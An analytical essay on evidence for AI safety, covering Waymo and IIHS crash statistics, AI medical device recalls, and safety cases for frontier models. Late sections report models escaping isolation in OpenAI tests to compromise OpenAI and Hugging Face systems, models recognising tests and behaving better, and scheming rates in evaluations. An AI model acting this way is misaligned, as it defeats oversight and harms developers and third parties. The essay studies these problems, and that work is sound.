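A system could also detect obstacles from further away by reacting to every shadow. Tagiew therefore proposes plotting the distance at which a system detects a given share of obstacles against its false alarms per hour. False alarms are disruptive on a railway, because many trains can't release the emergency brake until they have stopped. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to measure false alarms by human drivers too.

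### From a trial result to a claim

In a safety case, a trial result is evidence for one claim. Imagine a hospital that wants to adopt the screening method from MASAI. Its safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In the trial's conditions, AI-supported reading leads to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading | MASAI |
| The hospital's conditions are similar enough to the trial's | Comparison of patients, X-ray machines, screening intervals and radiologists' experience |
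| The installed software is at least as good as the trial version | Both versions tested on the same stored X-rays |
| Radiologists remain as careful as they were in the trial | Regular second readings of a sample of low-scoring examinations |
| A computer failure won't cause anyone's results to be lost | Engineering tests and a procedure for returning to double reading |

If one radiologist normally reads each examination at this hospital, the comparator is different and the first claim provides little evidence about whether the AI would make screening safer there. The test on stored X-rays is inexpensive, but it measures only changes in the program's scores and not how radiologists respond to them. Radiologists might look less carefully at low-scoring examinations after years in which low scores were nearly always right, and a trial that recruited women for 20 months could easily miss such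 a change.

Rare harms also need separate evidence. If a particular failure did not occur among the 53,043 women in the AI group, the trial would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 17,700. A national programme could still have more than 50 such failures for every million women it screened in a year. The hospital would have to use hazard analysis to look for possible causes and keep monitoring the system in use.

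## Safety records of deployed systems

An AI system that has been in use long enough has its own accident record. Waymo's driverless taxis have the largest detailed public record so far. Apollo Go, a Chinese competitor, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government doesn't release crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

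### Waymo's figures to June 2026

On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
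|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

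Waymo shows its confidence intervals only on charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts, treating the human benchmark as exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not mistakes in the benchmark.

Results for single cities can be based on very few crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two in the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

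The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found the same reduction, with an interval from 87% to 99%. But the reduction in rear-end injury crashes was only 48%, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's total.

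### How to make a human benchmark

Waymo's crashes are relatively easy to count because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators to report them under its Standing General Order. Figures for human drivers come from police records and official estimates of how far people drive, and researchers have to make several adjustments before the two sets of figures are comparable.

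Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways because its comparison covers only surface streets. Robotaxis spend more time than most cars in dense districts, where crashes are more common, so Waymo divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and gives more weight to the cells where its cars drive most. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) shows that this weighting raised the human benchmark by 18% to 29%, depending on the outcome.

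Human drivers also don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. It doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The table shows how much these two adjustments matter for injury crashes. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The figures are approximate because the 29% adjustment for location comes from data up to July 2024.

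| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| With both adjustments, as published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the adjustment for location | 2.9 | 77% |
| Without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 2.6 | 74% |
| Without either | 2.0 | 66% |

Waymo does much better than human drivers in every row. For a car with a worse record, the adjustments could determine whether it looks safer than human drivers. A car with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would look 34% safer than human drivers with both adjustments and 26% more dangerous without them.

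Another decision is whether to count crashes or the vehicles involved in them. When two human drivers collide, the mileage statistics include both cars, so the benchmark has to count both too. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, and 3.3 vehicles were involved in those crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower number would make them look much worse than they are.

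Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better brakes and warning systems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively. The age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

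The benchmark is still the average driver. Waymo says a benchmark for attentive drivers would be hard to calculate because nobody knows exactly how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's record, attentive drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. That would be surprising, but the public data can't rule it out.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of robotaxis and human drivers. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed the robotaxi crashes that people would not normally have reported, rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total.

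The three researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, mostly because they weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human at the wheel. For the remaining 736, they read the operators' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

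| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The human and Waymo totals include the cities in different proportions, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of 67%.

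The result for Austin is based on only two crashes, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from 88% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

The San Francisco results are harder to interpret. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars, which drove mainly in the city, with people driving anywhere in an urban area that includes Oakland. Their human benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's current human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest presumably comes from comparing dense city streets with the whole region. The official estimates of miles driven by people are also uncertain. In 2024 the estimate rose by 29% for the San Francisco area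 and fell by 18% for Phoenix, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting.

The judgement about which crashes people would report matters even more. Without it, the count for Waymo's driverless cars would be 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate. But Waymo's rate would match the human one only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, which seems very unlikely.

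To check their judgements, they searched the federal records for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method probably overstated the number of crashes that people would report. But these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they kept, so it isn't clear that the method overstated the number.

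The study is also not fully independent of Waymo. It uses Waymo's mileage figures, because no one else has any, and two of its authors worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such studies. Still, Waymo comes out much safer under two quite different ways of handling unreported crashes.

### Empty cars and rear-end collisions

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, for example on its way to the next passenger. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Crashes involving the empty cars caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% for the occupied cars. Having fewer people on board to injure is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the car drives better.

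Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured how much empty cars lower the share of crashes that injure someone, using data from all American operators. Among crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This calculation covers how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments are down by 82% too.

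Most of Waymo's remaining crashes begin with another driver's mistake. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24, another road user ran into it from a different direction. In two, nothing touched the Waymo. The other four were less clear, including the one involving the girl in Santa Monica.

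However, the descriptions come from the companies, who have an interest in how they read. Jang had a language model classify such descriptions and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. The contact points showed that the automated car had run into something in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. In 7.5% of the crashes where the operator had recorded an injury elsewhere on the form, the description did not mention one.

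A car can also contribute to being hit from behind by braking unexpectedly. In one of the 78 crashes, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars therefore don't seem to be hit from behind more often than other cars, though they avoid other types of crash much better.

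### Too few miles for a claim about deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. They have been in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, an SUV ran into a line of cars waiting at a red light, one of which was an empty Waymo. This was the first fatal crash involving any fully driverless car, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car and died.

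IIHS's data on human drivers allow a rough comparison. In the four areas, excluding freeways, 4,895 vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six Waymo cars would have been in fatal crashes by June 2026. If Waymo's true rate matched the human rate, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer of its cars being in fatal crashes, so the difference narrowly misses the usual 95% standard.

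With two fatal crashes, the method described earlier for tests with failures requires about 286 million miles. Waymo will have passed that distance by now, but a third fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 350 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure for two deaths was higher, at 578 million miles, because they used deaths per mile on all American roads. The IIHS figure leaves out freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice.

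Waymo's excellent record on serious injuries doesn't establish that its fatality rate is low. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes that cause a serious injury or death is fatal. If Waymo's three such crashes include its two fatal ones, its share is two in three. That may well be bad luck with numbers this small, especially as other drivers caused the collisions, but it shows the risk of inferring one rate from the other.

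### Harm that crash counts miss

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it safely. Two minutes and 18 seconds after it stopped, an SUV tried to get round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

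The crash doesn't count in Waymo's comparison with human drivers because nothing touched the Waymo. Excluding untouched vehicles is fair in one sense, since police records don't list them either. But it favours robotaxis if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do, and nobody publishes figures on that.

A driverless car can cause harm without a collision by blocking a road. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its operating area, braked abruptly and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes, according to a passenger. The journalist Andrew Hawkins reported the same month that another Waymo had blocked an ambulance in Austin. Such events rarely appear in the federal crash data, and if a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, Waymo's record would not include the death.

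These failures can also affect many cars at once. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi that belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors and then Waymo's main competitor. The taxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

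Earlier that year, Cruise had published a comparison in which its driverless cars had fewer than half as many collisions as human ride-hail drivers. But *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), which used data from companies and regulators, found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed significantly more often per mile than the paper's human benchmark, while Waymo's crashed less often. The data covered only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and one million for Waymo.

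Cruise's comparison couldn't have revealed this hazard even if it had been correct. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stopped car in a traffic lane is dangerous. But it is disastrous if someone is trapped under the car, and most human drivers who had just seen a person go under the bonnet would stop and look. A table of crash rates would count the whole event as one injury crash that someone else started. Engineers would have had to find the danger through hazard analysis, by asking when the planned response to a crash could make things worse.

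The crash also showed how much field data depend on the operator's honesty. Regulators alleged that Cruise had withheld video of the dragging (Andrew Hawkins, *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles*, 2023), and the company later settled with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully. Cruise stopped all driverless operation the month of the crash, and its robotaxi programme never recovered.

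Cruise's car in San Francisco should not have pulled over after its crash, because a pedestrian was trapped underneath, but staying still can also be a mistake. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until the emergency services lifted it off. A fixed rule, whether to pull over after every crash or never to move, would therefore be wrong in some crashes. The car needs a way to detect whether someone is trapped, or a remote assistant who can find out quickly.

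### Other companies and later software

Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe other robotaxis are. Operators have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell how common crashes are at the companies that keep their mileage private. Tesla also redacts its descriptions of the crashes.

Jang tried to include every operator by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was only 19% to 56% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. This method can show which crashes a system is relatively good at avoiding, but if a company's cars crashed ten times as often in every category, its mix would be the same. The pooled data also mostly reflect Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless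 crashes under the broader of Jang's two definitions. Under the narrower definition, it accounts for all but one crash, because Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator and Waymo did not.

Software changes raise a similar problem within one company. In 2024, Waymo recalled its software after a car hit a utility pole while pulling over. In his blog Safe Autonomy, Philip Koopman asks how software that gave poles a low "damage score" had passed reviews, simulation and road tests. Waymo's published totals combine miles driven before and after that fix with miles from every other software version since 2020.

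Waymo defends this practice by correctly noting that recent miles dominate the total. It drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 17 million a month. That is enough to check a new version against human drivers fairly quickly, since they would have between three and four serious crashes in a month's worth of those miles. Checking it against the previous version is much harder because Waymo has had only about one serious crash per 90 million miles. An update that made such crashes five times as common would cause only about one a month, and even several months of data might not distinguish that increase from bad luck.

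### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has less field evidence of this kind because nobody publishes how often hospitals use each device or how often its mistakes harm patients, so researchers have studied recalls instead. In the United States, nearly all AI devices reach the market after the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which often requires no new study with patients.

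In an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, a test of how well a device works on real patients or their data. This lack of validation plausibly leads to early recalls. For example, a program that analyses heart scans might match its predecessor on the manufacturer's stored images but make mistakes on images from another hospital's scanner. A clinical study could have revealed those mistakes before anyone relied on the program.

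But the recalls don't prove that missing validation caused the faults. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may have been under more pressure to launch early. They may also have sold more units of each device, which gave users more chances to notice a fault. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare validated and unvalidated devices of the same type after the same amount of use.

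A recall is also a poor measure of harm. It may mean that a device injured patients, or that a careful manufacturer found a small error and corrected it with an update. A device that nobody monitors may never be recalled, even if it misses many tumours. The study had no figures for how often doctors made the same errors without the devices, so the 6% recall rate can't show whether using AI to replace or assist doctors made patients safer.

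## General-purpose AI models without a conventional counterpart

The recalled medical devices each had a stated use, and nearly all had a predecessor. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may have neither. The same model can write a poem, check a contract and suggest a drug dose. Its developers discover many of its abilities by testing it after training. For some tasks, such as judging which of two business proposals is better, experts disagree about the right answer, which makes equivalent safety hard to define.

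### Judging a model and judging its use

Assessors can examine a model by itself or inside a particular application. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls these upstream and downstream safety. Upstream, assessors ask what the model can do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Downstream, they ask what harm it could do in a stated job, given the people and safeguards around it.

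Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong answer to one in 100 questions about medicines. In a hospital where a pharmacist checks every answer and catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, one answer in 1,000 is still dangerously wrong after the check. In an app that sends the answers straight to patients, the rate stays at one in 100, a difference that testing the model alone could not reveal.

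Upstream tests are still useful, because some capabilities are worrying in any application and a fault in a popular model can appear in thousands of products. Habli and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers should show with high confidence that a model doesn't hide its behaviour during tests. But they also suggest that nobody should call the model safe or unsafe until its use is known.

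### No worse than the present practice

If nobody can define the right answer, a manufacturer can still compare the model with whatever does the job now. Lee and colleagues, the CSIRO researchers who reviewed 112 papers on safety cases, call their pattern for this "marginal risk without ground truth". Its top claim is that the new system is at least as safe as the comparator, which may be a group of people or an old program that nobody has assessed.

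Assessors can't count errors without right answers, so they use substitutes. They might check whether the system gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, how well it does on controlled tasks, and how it copes when testers try to provoke failures. If *R* is the resulting measure of risk, the marginal risk is

*MR* = *R*_new − *R*_old.

The assessors then have to show that *MR* is below a margin fixed in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial. They may also need to argue that this comparator is suitable.

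Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to a government pilot for evaluating suppliers' bids for public contracts. Normally two officials independently score each bid for compliance, value for money and risk. They settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, replaced one of the officials. It received each bid with the policies and scoring rules. The team deliberately did not train it on past decisions, because that might have led it to agree with officials by copying their habits.

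The claim is that the new process, in which an official and an AI score each tender, is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, which uses two officials. To test this, pairs of each kind scored 200 synthetic tenders. Two officials were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases, and an official and the AI in 2.8%. This gives a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is slightly better.

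That difference is less than half a tender in 200. Lee and colleagues also set a limit of 5%, but they compare it with the 2.8% rather than with the marginal risk they had defined. The calculations below show that this choice matters. They count each tender once and treat the two sets of results as independent.

| What the 5% limit applies to | Result | 95% confidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
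| Inconsistency of the new pair | 2.8% | Upper limit between 5% and 6% | The trial is slightly too small to show that the rate is below 5% |
| Increase over two officials | −0.2 points | Between −3.5 and +3.1 points | The limit would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8% |

A more basic problem is that two evaluators can agree and both be wrong. Two copies of one model with identical settings might never disagree, but the second would not be an independent check on the first. If the official and the AI both prefer well-written bids to good ones, they will look reliable while making the same mistakes. The researchers could have planted known defects in some tenders, such as a missing insurance certificate, and counted how many each pair overlooked. They also measured fairness and the quality of the justifications, but published comparative figures only for inconsistency.

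Lee and colleagues decided that they didn't need to defend using two officials as the comparator, because procurement rules already accept that practice. But a government can accept a practice for decades without measuring how often officials pick the wrong supplier. The trial therefore supports the claim that replacing one official with the system probably doesn't make disagreements much more common, but it doesn't show that the government can safely adopt the system.

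Even that claim applies only to the version of GPT-4o tested, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model. For updates, Lee and colleagues suggest showing "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. The government would need a margin here too. It should also keep comparing new versions with the two officials, to prevent the gradual decline that can occur across successive medical devices.

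### The BIG argument

The BIG argument starts from the whole system in its stated use and treats the model as one part of it. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded": it weighs safety against other ethical concerns, links social questions to technical ones, and builds on established safety practice. It has four linked parts, which might look like this for the tender system:

| Argument | What it covers | Invented claim for the tender system |
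|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Who benefits, who bears the risk, and which trade-offs are fair | Small suppliers don't bear most of the wrong rejections |
| System safety | Hazards and controls in the whole system | The official has the time and authority to overrule the AI |
| Purpose-specific model | Data, requirements and tests for this task | With the scoring rules in front of it, the model finds bids that break them |
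| General-purpose model | Capabilities that are worrying in any use | The model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test |

SACE and AMLAS, the York frameworks for autonomous systems and their learned components, provide the second and third parts. The links between the parts let a reviewer trace a possible harm down to a test of the model and see when a technical claim depends on people. For example, even with good software, an official is a poor safeguard if they are afraid to contradict the AI.

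The BIG argument can include a comparison with present practice but doesn't require one. In one example, a neural network on a satellite looks for wildfires. It must find 95% of the active fires its instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres, and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire's start. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. Only the false-alarm requirement is a comparison with the existing service, so the satellite could meet all the requirements and still miss more fires than that service does.

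Habli and colleagues also explain why engineers should observe current practice before using it as a comparator. In intensive care, written procedure requires a nurse to have a prescription before giving an intravenous drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that always required a prescription first would follow the procedure more closely than the staff do, but might delay urgent treatment.

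The part about general-purpose models is the weakest of the four. For each dangerous capability, developers have to argue either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls sufficiently reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has had no independent scrutiny. Their paper therefore shows where this evidence belongs in a safety case, but not how much is enough.

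### Safety cases for frontier models

Most work on safety cases for general-purpose AI models comes from people concerned with frontier models, the most capable of these models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that developers increasingly need to explain why their systems are safe enough. They see safety cases as useful for both companies' own rules and government regulation. This seems reasonable for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed standards.

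Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute researches them. Much of the published work consists of sketches. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a model trained through debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. It makes four claims: the model has become good at debating, good debaters are mostly honest, the model won't become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

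Testers could measure the first claim directly. The second is much harder, because a model might win debates by being persuasive. The fourth depends on the application, so even a safety case about a model's honesty must address how people will use the model. The sketch presents these difficulties as open research problems and doesn't claim to show that any model is safe.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

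卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training cover the training, the isolation of the model from other computers, and live monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for weaknesses in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case, including the chief scientist, can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically.

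The dissenting report is a good way to counter confirmation bias, and it resembles the countercase from Assurance 2.0. But the author and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. Under the guidelines, internal oversight bodies and auditors can see the safety case, while the public is promised only the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

### The criticism from safety engineering

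*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan at York, finds that safety cases for frontier models fall well short of established practice. Its main objection is that these cases usually justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing bad enough to prevent it. Aircraft engineers test whether an engine can withstand bird strikes, but they also rely on design decisions made years earlier. By the same standard, an AI developer should justify its training data, training methods and choice of architecture, then keep the case up to date until it retires the model.

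The second objection is that the hazards are unclear. An influential proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold. In ordinary safety engineering it would be a hazard from the start, just as a spinning blade is a hazard before anyone touches it.

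In one example safety case, the top goal is to show that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, the argument addresses controls during development, at release and afterwards. For instance, if developers can't remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, they train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further safeguards. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

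This structure is better, but its evidence boxes cite published research rather than results for a particular model. The example also doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. The paper points out that any chance of human extinction might count as infinitely severe, and suggests using ALARP to deal with this. But ALARP doesn't help, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Somebody would have to set a tolerable probability instead.

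OpenAI's guidelines address part of the first objection, since they apply before and during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, as well as the response to incidents. The York paper acknowledges that earlier work by Buhl and colleagues briefly discusses safety throughout a system's life. The paper's criticism of how hazards are defined still seems right, because a developer can't show that it has controlled an undefined danger.

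Both sides also rely on the success of safety cases in other industries. Feakins and his co-authors argue that this precedent supports safety cases for AI only if developers adopt the methods behind it. But there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, so the precedent is weaker than either side suggests. Buhl and colleagues say safety cases are common in aviation, but regulators don't require them for the airborne side of civil aviation.

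### Where an agent ends

The York critics assume that established methods would help if developers used them properly. Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, is less sure. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that anyone who applies these methods to highly capable AI immediately faces unsolved scientific problems. These problems belong to "agent foundations", the theory of what it means for something to have goals and act on them.

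Safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary around the parts the designer is responsible for, which are usually the parts under the designer's control. Everything else is the environment. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things nobody on the team can control. For the saw, the camera, computer, blade and brake belong inside, and the operator's gloves and the workshop lights belong outside. The operational design domain then specifies which gloves and how much light the saw is designed to work with.

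It is harder to draw a boundary around an AI agent that can write programs, use websites and delegate work. If an agent leaves a program running on another company's server, the developer must either exclude that program, and ignore a risk that its own product created, or include it and take responsibility for a machine the developer can't switch off.

The operating domain has a similar problem, because an agent, unlike a saw, can change its own surroundings. In the formula from Kläs and colleagues, *p*_out is the probability of being outside the intended conditions. For an agent, this probability depends partly on its own behavior, which the safety case was supposed to establish.

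A recent incident fits Long's argument less well than it first seems to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The boundary was still clear, and OpenAI could tell that its models had crossed it. An ordinary safety case would have included a claim that the controls work, and the incident would have refuted that claim.

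Long's objection is stronger for claims about the model itself. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that designers impose, such as having no internet connection, from limits that are supposed to lie within the model, such as having no persistent goals. Engineers can inspect a network connection, but there is no accepted test for persistent goals, and it isn't even clear what would count as one.

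Designers can try to avoid depending on such claims. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies system-safety methods to agents built on language models. One is STPA, a hazard analysis developed by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. Engineers who use it list the actions that control a process and ask when each would be dangerous. If a tender agent could send letters awarding contracts, they might require an official to sign every letter. They could do this without a theory of the agent's goals, but they would have to be sure that no letter could go out unsigned.

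The objection therefore matters little for a system that reads bids and returns scores, but a great deal for an agent with broad access and few fixed tasks. Developers can make the boundary clearer by giving the agent fewer permissions, but this makes it somewhat less useful, as with the shuttle bus on its isolated track.

### Models that recognise tests

Claims about a frontier model's behaviour depend heavily on tests, which are good evidence only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Developers no longer assume that it does. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. OpenAI therefore considers the problem real enough to monitor, but the guidelines don't show how often it happens.

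Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without doing anything harmful. In the worst case, it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so only the tests it mistakes for real work show how it behaves in use.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Harmful actions in real use ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| 50% | 1,500 | More than 1 in 500 |
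| 90% | 300 | More than 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | More than about 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | Nothing |

Running more tests of the same kind helps in the middle rows but not in the last row. The table is pessimistic, because a model may recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. But the developer needs evidence that the model does so, and that evidence can't come only from tests the model recognises.

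*Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reduced the rate of "scheming" in tests from over 10% to under 1%. The paper suggests that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. If part of the reduction came from models recognising more of the tests, the rate in real use would be higher than 1%.

Records of real work avoid some of this difficulty. OpenAI's guidelines require tamper-proof records of what agents do during training, evaluation and internal use. These records can show behaviour that never appears in a test, but only after the model has had the chance to do harm, and only if someone recognises the harm in the logs.

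An ordinary saw guard works no better when an inspector is watching, but a manufacturer can design a product to perform better during tests, as Volkswagen did with the emission controls of its diesel cars. People also behave differently when they know they are being tested, like the train drivers who watched for cubes on a simulated track. In a trial that compares a model with people, both may therefore look safer than they are in daily work, and the difference between them may change after the trial.
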